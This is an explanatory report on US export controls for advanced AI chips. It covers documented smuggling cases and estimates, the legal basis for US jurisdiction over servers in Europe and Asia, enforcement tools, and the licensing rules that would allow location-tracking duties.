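# US Export Controls and the Tracking of AI Servers in Europe and Asia

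## Why does the United States want to know where AI chips abroad are?

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips determine who outside the United States may have the most powerful processors for training and running AI systems. The US government introduced the controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, and their main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. The controls still apply after the first sale. A chip lawfully exported to Malaysia may still need US permission before anyone moves it to China, and BIS can enforce that requirement only if it has some way of learning that the chip has moved.

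### From chip designer to data center

An AI server is a data-center computer that combines several advanced AI chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. The company that designs the chips often does not deliver the server. Nvidia, the American designer whose products figure in nearly every smuggling case, sells chips to computer makers, which add other firms' components and supply finished systems to data centers and cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the business this way to the US Senate in December 2026, according to ANI's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026).

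*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and some through distributors and resellers. There are only a few big distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and they rarely deal with the final customer. They work with resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world.

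When the EAR require permission for an export, the exporter applies to BIS for a license, which approves a particular transaction with a particular buyer. A license exception lets an exporter who meets its stated requirements ship without applying. A license condition is a duty that BIS writes into a license and that the parties must fulfill for the approval to remain valid. One such duty could be to report each year where the servers are. BIS can impose these conditions only through a license, so whether it can require such reports depends on which servers in Europe and Asia need one, which is the subject of a November 2026 rule.

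### How chips go astray

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, user or use that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not authorized. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Smugglers have labeled such shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS also models a second pathway for larger volumes, in which smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy in bulk from a server builder or chip designer,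 and send on only some of what they bought, so a visitor to the company would find a working data center.

An exporter's papers contain little about resale, because they record only the first buyer and what that buyer declared. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. However, a seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs ("red flags"), and may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes a stronger duty to trace end users down the supply chain, and still finds gaps in enforcement.

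A foreign reseller is liable too, since US law still applies to the goods abroad. But to prove a violation, BIS may need to see the reseller's records or inspect its premises, which is hard without the local government's help. The license applications and export filings BIS already has are a poor substitute, because they show how many servers have gone to a customer over time but not how many it has on site today. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low in effectiveness and think that the checks alone would work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

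### Dummy servers and missing chips

The most detailed public account of a diversion is an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed on March 19, 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters identified it as Super Micro, which is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators. Liaw has since left the board, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026).

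Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false papers that presented it as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, and more broadly that most of what Company-1 ordered went the same way.

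The case matters to the tracking debate because of how the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors. For an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, they filled a rented warehouse with dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The scheme involved thousands of these dummies. The defendants later staged some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from the local law firm. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an inspector who compared serial numbers with a list could have been fooled. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works, which is one reason the tracking debate covers whether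 a server is running as well as where it is.

Electricity would have been another clue. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the Bangkok firm reported to have received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity to run them, in a country with a few hundred megawatts in total.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000, which at first left more than a third unaccounted for. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting further warehouses, but not how many it found there. It also gave US officials the names of eight data-center operators whose sites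 it had checked, but two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Megaspeed denies smuggling. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, but that the company had blocked some of the checks. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and Nvidia came to feel that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-sale list.

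Megaspeed also rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which used them over the network. Remote access is generally legal, Grunewald notes, so long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Senators tend to complain about the two practices together, as Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, did when he opened the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But a location check would not expose remote access, because a rented server stays at its documented location whoever is using it.

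### How much smuggling there is

The few firm figures in public records are small. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) reported that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and considers its totals almost certainly too low. The records are useful for showing the routes, but the volume they document is well under one percent of the Super Micro orders.

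The volume of smuggling has to be estimated with models. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The most recent large estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. It measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely smuggled data-center chip. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

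Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, in which the chips allegedly diverted or missing add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light (but perhaps as little as 10 percent, or as much as 80). The second method multiplies the number of gray-market vendors in China by the volume each one handles. The two medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, and the published estimate blends them.

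| Period | Earlier estimate, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Epoch AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not three independent measurements. The newsletter ChinaTalk built its total on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its gray-market calculation on the CNAS method. Also, two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. No court has decided the Super Micro case, and Epoch AI acknowledges that possibly none of the chips missing in the Megaspeed case went to China. If Nvidia has located substantially all of those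 chips, most of the Megaspeed entry would not count as diversion. It is still hard to argue from this evidence that smuggling is negligible, because even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is a very large number of chips. Nobody can currently say whether the true figure is closer to that number or to five times as much, and CNAS treats better information about the scale of smuggling as a priority in its own right.

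Nvidia long disputed that its AI chips were being diverted. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang said in Taiwan in May 2025, arguing that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to keep track of. Quartz contrasted this with what Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary, told lawmakers that year: "It's happening. It's a fact." Huang changed his position on December 3, 2026, when he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted anything. He said the smuggling happens further down the chain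 of sales, with "our customers' customers' customer". This matches what advocates of tracking say about how much a seller can see.

### Trackers in the packaging

In August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted. People in the supply chain described trackers, some about the size of a smartphone, in the packaging of Dell and Super Micro servers. In one 2024 case, smaller trackers were hidden inside the servers. BIS is typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may also take part. As early as 1985, customs officers put a tracker in a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for trackers.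 According to an August 2025 court filing, one alleged conspirator told another to look carefully for a tracker.

The tracking devices went only into selected shipments under investigation. Agents install them with a judge's warrant or administrative approval, sometimes with the consent of a company that is not itself a suspect, to build a case against particular people. A general system for tracking AI chips would instead cover every chip of a certain kind, continue for years after delivery, and require no suspicion of anyone.

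Part of the case for going that far is that BIS does not have the budget to send inspectors to every data center. CNAS calculated in 2025 that three reported smuggling deals had likely made about $140 million in profit, more than double what BIS had to spend on export enforcement in a year. CNAS therefore proposed that BIS use ordinary licensing to make chip owners outside the United States prove periodically that their chips are not in China. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks by law.

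Such a duty would fall mostly on owners who have done nothing wrong. The diversions described above ran mainly through Southeast Asia, and none through a European data center. If a university in Germany or a cloud company in Japan bought its servers lawfully and still has them, a US agent has no grounds for suspicion to show a judge. Could US regulators still require such an owner to show where its servers are and whether they are running?

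## On what legal basis does US law apply to a server in another country?

Congress gave the Commerce Department its authority over exported goods in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Items that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. A server in another country can be subject to the EAR if it was made in the United States, contains enough American parts, or was made using American technology or machinery.

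Suppose a cloud company in Germany buys a server from a manufacturer in Taiwan, which assembles it there and ships it to Frankfurt. Nvidia designed the server's AI chips in California, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced them. The hardware has never been in the United States, and neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

### From Taiwan to Frankfurt

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* first lists everything physically in the United States, including goods in transit, and all US-origin items "wherever located" as subject to the EAR. A server assembled in the United States, as many in the Super Micro case allegedly were, therefore remains subject to the EAR in Frankfurt, however often it is resold. The German company's server is not covered on this ground because the EAR treat hardware produced abroad as foreign-made, even though an American firm designed the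 chips.

A foreign-made server can still be subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up more than a certain share of its value, known as the de minimis level. The level is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. "Controlled" content means parts that would themselves need a license for that destination. If a $300,000 server contains $45,000 worth of such parts, the share is 15 percent, which is below the level for most destinations but above the level for Iran. For Germany the share is probably close to zero, because few ordinary server parts need a license to go there. The AI chips, by far the most expensive components, do not count as American content because TSMC made them in Taiwan.

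The de minimis rule also has exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the November 2026 rule, describes a new one, under which nobody may rely on the de minimis levels if they know the chips are for a data center that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies without the required license.

The foreign direct product rule brings the German company's server under US law. BIS has several versions of the rule for different goods and targets. The version for advanced computing, § 734.9(h) of the EAR, has a product test and a destination test.

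A chip in the control-list entries for advanced AI chips passes the product test if it is the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or any "major component" of that factory, is itself a direct product of such technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine is enough. TSMC's advanced factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so in practice every advanced AI chip they make passes. The assembled server must also pass, as a computer containing such chips. Nvidia's design work on the circuit boards, or American test equipment in the assembly plant, would usually be enough.

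The destination test now covers every country, since it is met when there is "knowledge" that the product is going to "any location worldwide". The rule covered only goods bound for China when BIS introduced it in October 2022. A year later BIS extended it to several dozen other countries and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Even then, the rule did not cover a Taiwanese-made server sold to an ordinary German buyer, unless someone meant to send it on to a covered destination.

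The worldwide scope of § 734.9(h) came from BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which would have created a global licensing system for AI chips. BIS never enforced that system and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the provision's worldwide scope. US jurisdiction over the server in Frankfurt therefore rests on § 734.9(h).

A buyer can hardly tell from the machine itself whether it is subject to the EAR. BIS provides a model certificate that suppliers can use to state that a product would be subject to the EAR, but they do not have to issue one. BIS can also notify a particular company that certain foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR and need a license. It may give this notice orally if written notice follows within two working days.

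### Subject to the EAR, but often without a license

The German company does not necessarily need permission to buy its server. BIS warns against confusing "subject to the EAR" with a license requirement. Under its *General Prohibitions*, people may proceed without a license unless the regulations require one. The sale of a foreign direct product is unlawful only if another part of the EAR requires a license and the seller has neither a license nor a license exception.

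BIS does not currently require a license for AI chips going to Germany, so an ordinary German buyer needs none. But if the company in Frankfurt had a Chinese parent, the same server would need a license, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, which describes guidance BIS issued in May 2026.

For tracking, the reporting duties attached to a license or license exception matter more than jurisdiction. If BIS imposes such a duty, General Prohibition Nine of the EAR makes any breach of it a violation in itself (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). But a German company that needed neither a license nor an exception to buy its server has accepted no such duty. Even though the server is subject to the EAR, the company does not have to tell BIS where it is or whether it is switched on.

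BIS could change that by regulation. The EAR describe how far BIS has used its statutory authority, but BIS states that they do not define the limits of that authority. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license or an exception for AI chips going to almost any country, including Germany, and a future rule could do the same.

### Duties that stay with the server

Even without a license, the owner has some obligations, most of which begin when the server moves or changes hands. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Giving it a new user or a new use within the same country is an in-country transfer. If the German company moves its server from Frankfurt to Munich and keeps using it as before, it has done neither. Sending the server to the company's own data center in Poland is a reexport under US law, although for EU customs purposes the server has not left the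 single market. Selling it to another German firm is an in-country transfer. For each reexport or transfer, the company must check whether the new destination, user or use requires a license.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, the owner or operator of a foreign data center may now also need a license if the center starts supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner or operator that had no part in the original export. The operator is responsible for noticing such a change in use, even when the servers have not moved.

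Many of these duties depend on the same "knowledge" standard that applies to Nvidia and the server builders. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and what an employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor. But where there are no warning signs, the standard does not require an owner to look for problems, and it does not require regular reports.

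The recordkeeping rules also require less than a tracking system would need. People under US jurisdiction who take part in covered transactions must keep the relevant records for five years and produce them on request. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the records listed in § 762.2(a) do not include inventory logs. A German buyer could keep every contract and invoice the rules require and still have no document showing which rack the server is in.

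The broadest duty is General Prohibition Ten. Anyone who knows that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with an item subject to the EAR may not buy, sell, finance, transport, store, use or service that item. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* confirms that the prohibition covers "a non-U.S. Third Party". If the German company discovers that its second-hand server reached the seller through an unlawful reexport, it may not keep running the server or, strictly speaking, even store it. A repair firm that knows the history may not fix it. The remedy is to ask BIS for permission.

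BIS has used this prohibition to warn even users with no direct connection to an American exporter. In May 2025 it announced that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, with penalties that could include fines and imprisonment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. Huawei is a Chinese company and the chips are Chinese designs, but BIS reasoned that someone had probably broken US law in designing or making them, so a later user could also be liable.

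Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that General Prohibition Ten could give a tracking requirement much greater force. The article discusses a draft US rule that the government withdrew in March 2026, and supposes that BIS had made location checks a precondition for a license exception. A research institute in Europe or Asia whose servers left their approved location could then lose the exception, and its service providers could also become liable. This reading of the law is plausible, because General Prohibition Nine would make the breach of terms a violation, and General Prohibition Ten would bar anyone who knew about it from maintaining the machines. But the argument depends on a separate location requirement, since General Prohibition Ten does not require anyone to report the location of servers that are not involved in a violation.

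### Fines, indictments and loss of supply

Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways the US can pursue foreign resellers. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own authority, and the Justice Department can seek an indictment and extradition. The 2018 act sets the maximum civil penalty per violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

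Fines and criminal charges can both be hard to enforce against a company with no American business. Courts generally do not collect a foreign government's regulatory fines. Germany's constitution forbids extraditing German citizens except to other EU states or an international court, so a German manager indicted in the United States could avoid extradition by staying in Germany. A third country might still arrest and extradite the manager if they travelled there.

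Companies with something at stake in the United States tend to settle. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over the sale of more than seven million drives to Huawei. BIS alleged that the foreign-made drives fell under a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei, and Seagate's company in Singapore was a party to the settlement. The case shows that BIS is willing to enforce such a rule against sales of foreign-made goods, but because it was settled, no court examined whether every detail of BIS's interpretation was correct.

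BIS's strongest means of enforcement is probably its power to cut off a company's supplies. It can issue a denial order, which bars a company from receiving goods subject to the EAR. In April 2018 it issued one against ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement. Within weeks, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It got the order lifted by paying a further $1 billion and placing $400 million in escrow. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, which means that suppliers need a license to send it goods subject to the EAR. A committee of US agencies decides whether to list a company, without a trial.

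If BIS added a data center's owner to the Entity List, the restrictions would affect machines the owner already has as well as future orders. BIS applies the same controls to hardware and to the software keys that allow it to run, so a supplier would need a license to provide any key after the listing, even if the original sale needed none. The owner would also have trouble getting spare parts. Buying replacement AI servers from Taiwan would not avoid the restrictions, because the foreign direct product rule applies worldwide.

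In the November rule, BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and will consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status for the country in the US control system. A host government that protects a company from US enforcement might therefore put other companies' access to chips at risk.

### Getting through the data center's door

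BIS cannot enter a data center in Frankfurt on its own authority, because its officials have no police powers in Germany and a US warrant has no effect there. Fudan University warns that the Commerce Department "may claim the authority to send officials into data centers" abroad to inspect servers and read operating logs. Existing US rules do not go that far, but BIS does list investigations, post-shipment checks, and "requiring and obtaining information from persons" among the activities it may undertake abroad. It also commits its officials to act there with due care and in line with US international agreements and, "to the extent possible", the host nation's laws.

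The qualifier "to the extent possible" gives BIS some discretion under US law, but it does not replace the host country's permission. Under its power to require information, BIS could in principle send the German company a letter asking where its servers are. If the company ignored the letter, a US court could compel an answer only if it had jurisdiction over the company, which is doubtful if the company has no presence in the United States.

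End-use checks therefore rely on cooperation. BIS stations export control officers at US diplomatic posts, including one in Frankfurt. The officers arrange visits with the company and, where necessary, the host government. Some countries require little formality. China agreed in 2004 to a procedure under which its Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends an official along. Switzerland makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorization. Where the host state requires its own consent, the owner's consent is not enough, even if it is written into a US license.

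When a check does not take place, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use license exceptions for that company, and for other goods subject to the EAR they must get a signed statement in which it promises, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks. In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for cases in which the host government prevents a check. After 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

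The policy produced results quickly. In December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China's Ministry of Commerce had allowed checks, and moved several Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not. The need for host-state consent therefore limits what US officials may do, but the company bears the consequences of a refusal, even when its government made the decision.

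### International law and the Siberian pipeline

International law restricts a state's power to enforce its laws abroad more than its power to make laws that apply there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but left states much more freedom to apply their laws to people and property abroad. Most governments and lawyers now expect a state to have some recognized link to what it regulates, such as the territory where an act took place, the nationality of the person, or a threat to the state's security.

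The rule against enforcement on foreign soil clearly bars US officials from inspecting a data center in Frankfurt uninvited. It is less clear whether the United States may regulate a server there at all. The server is in Germany and has a German owner, and the use of American equipment in its production in Taiwan is not a traditional basis for jurisdiction. The remaining basis is US national security, which is a fairly strong argument for a server on its way to a Chinese military laboratory and a much weaker one for a server that a German company uses to run office software.

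The United States can also argue that buyers consented, since they often sign promises about reexport. But such a promise binds the company that signed it, not a host country such as Germany. When Germany itself checks some of the small arms it has exported, the recipient country has agreed to the visits in advance.

European governments contested the US position openly in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned American exports for the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American technology licenses, including equipment already on order.

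The European Community protested in August that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their American origin gave the United States no jurisdiction over the people who held them abroad. Britain ordered four companies not to comply with the American ban. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When the first compressors left Le Havre, the Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology. It later imposed similar orders on other European suppliers.

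Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had refused to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union because of the ban. That September, a court in The Hague ordered it to deliver. The court could not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects inside the United States. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, citing an understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc. France promptly distanced itself from that understanding.

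The dispute shows that a determined ally can make its companies disregard a US reexport control, and that Washington may decide the quarrel is not worth pursuing. It did not settle the law, because the Dutch judgment bound only the parties, no international court ruled, and the United States never gave up the principle that foreign products of American technology can fall under its export law. Today's rule for AI chips applies that principle far more widely. The EU has since adopted a blocking statute against certain foreign laws, but under the EAR, complying with a foreign law still does not excuse breaking US rules. In October 2025 China announced its own controls of this kind, covering some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, but suspended them the following month.

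European governments may not resist US controls on AI servers as they resisted Reagan's sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. They wanted the pipeline, whereas few of them have any interest in helping smugglers send chips to China. But a demand to report on servers that never leave Germany might meet more resistance, since it would concern Germany's own computing infrastructure.

The other reason is that no European company makes a comparable substitute for Nvidia's most advanced chips. In 1982, a French company had a license to make the crucial turbine parts, so Europe could hope to finish the pipeline without American deliveries. If the German government ordered the cloud company to ignore BIS today, the order might protect the company in a German court, but it would not secure further shipments of servers.

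## Which AI servers in Europe and Asia need a US license today?

BIS can use a license condition to make an owner report a server's location only if the server needs a license. Most AI servers going to companies in Germany, France, Japan or South Korea do not need one. New servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand generally do, under a rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the public had commented on it. Two further license requirements apply in every country outside the United States. One covers servers for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and the other covers data centers that supply such companies with large amounts of computing power.

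| Destination or recipient | License requirement for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Germany, France, Japan, South Korea | None based on the country |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company and the reporting requirements are met |
| Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including China and Russia | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| Any country, if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | Yes |
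| Any country, if the data center supplies such companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP | Yes, except for commercial recommender systems |

These requirements apply to transactions, so a Malaysian company that installed a server in 2025 and still uses it for the same purpose does not need a license to keep it. Selling the server to another Malaysian company does require one, because the November rule also covers transfers within the five countries. Many of the servers already in Southeast Asia will therefore not face new license conditions until they are moved, transferred or put to a new use.

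### Southeast Asia and the older country groups

BIS groups countries by the risks it sees in exporting to them. Group D:1 is for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. BIS extended its AI chip controls to all three groups in October 2023. The groups then included Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in Asia, and Russia, Belarus and Moldova in Europe. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restores the license requirements for these groups.

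Cyprus, an EU member, was also in D:5 in 2023 because of an old arms embargo. But BIS excluded countries in Groups A:5 or A:6, its lists of more trusted destinations, so the license requirement did not apply to Cyprus or Israel. If the November rule restores the earlier requirement unchanged, the exclusion will return too.

Even in the D groups, some chips can be shipped without an individual license. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) set out the Advanced Computing Authorized license exception for specified items going to countries in D:1 or D:4 that are not also in D:5. The exception did not cover the most powerful data center chips, so it was of little use to anyone building a large AI cluster.

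The five countries added in November are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose them because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which fits the smuggling routes through Southeast Asia described in the Super Micro indictment. The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The United States could therefore extend the requirement to an ally without restoring a worldwide system.

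European and Japanese companies with data centers in Southeast Asia are already affected. A German cloud company that buys identical servers for Frankfurt and Malaysia needs a license only for those going to Malaysia. Singapore is studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia accepts it for American companies but objects to limits on other investors.

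### Germany, Japan and the end of the worldwide rule

The server's location does not create a license requirement for an ordinary buyer in Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, India or Taiwan. None of these places is in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or among the five countries added in November. The only location-based license requirement for AI chips that covered them was the worldwide one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has rescinded. A buyer anywhere may still need a license for other reasons, for example if it is on the Entity List.

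The AI Diffusion Rule would have put all these countries into one licensing system. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last days in office, under the title BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It divided the world into three tiers:

- Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could use a license exception for chips going to those same countries.
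- Most other countries received a national allocation of computing power, initially 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Poland, Austria, Portugal and Switzerland were in this tier, so the rule split the EU.
- Macau and the D:5 countries remained largely closed to advanced AI chips.

A data center operator could also apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these companies' chips would not count against the host country's allocation. Companies from the favored countries could apply for a universal authorization, and those from anywhere else except Macau and the D:5 countries could apply for a national one.

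BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and US partners and allies protested at the time. The unenforced text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months. During that time, the government also prepared a new draft rule, which it withdrew in March 2026. The November rule then removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR.

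The rescission removed the most obvious legal basis for a reporting duty on an ordinary data center in Frankfurt or Osaka. BIS could add such a duty to a license, a license exception or a validated end-user authorization, but the data center's owner will not need any of these.

### A Chinese parent company

A server going to Frankfurt needs a license if the recipient's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. There is no minimum quantity. A single server with eight H100s would need a license if it were going to a Chinese carmaker's research center in Munich, but not if it were going to a German carmaker there.

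BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. An earlier version of its regulations gave the example of "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" operating abroad. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section of the EAR as the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could not be sure whether it would still enforce the older one.

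In its guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that the older requirement still applied in every country outside the United States because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the preceding year as a possible loophole, during which advanced chips may have gone to Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Nobody has established how many chips did. BIS's reading fits the requirement's legal history, but exporters could reasonably have been confused, because BIS had moved the requirement into a section and then announced that it would not fully enforce that section.

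BIS allows genuine data center operators that otherwise follow the EAR to keep using, storing and servicing the chips in servers bought during that year "until further notice". Without this assurance, General Prohibition Ten could bar an operator from using servers that it knew had been exported without a required license.

Exporters have to check who owns a customer as well as where it is located. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises them to trace each customer's ownership to its ultimate owners. BIS and the seller learn more from this about who will receive a server than about where it will be in two years.

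### Data centers that rent to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them abroad. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, finds that the new rule materially narrows this freedom but does not entirely end it.

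BIS did this by regulating the chips that go into the data center. Under the new § 744.24 of the EAR, anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States, including Germany or Japan. Indirect access counts too, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid the requirement by renting through a reseller in Singapore.

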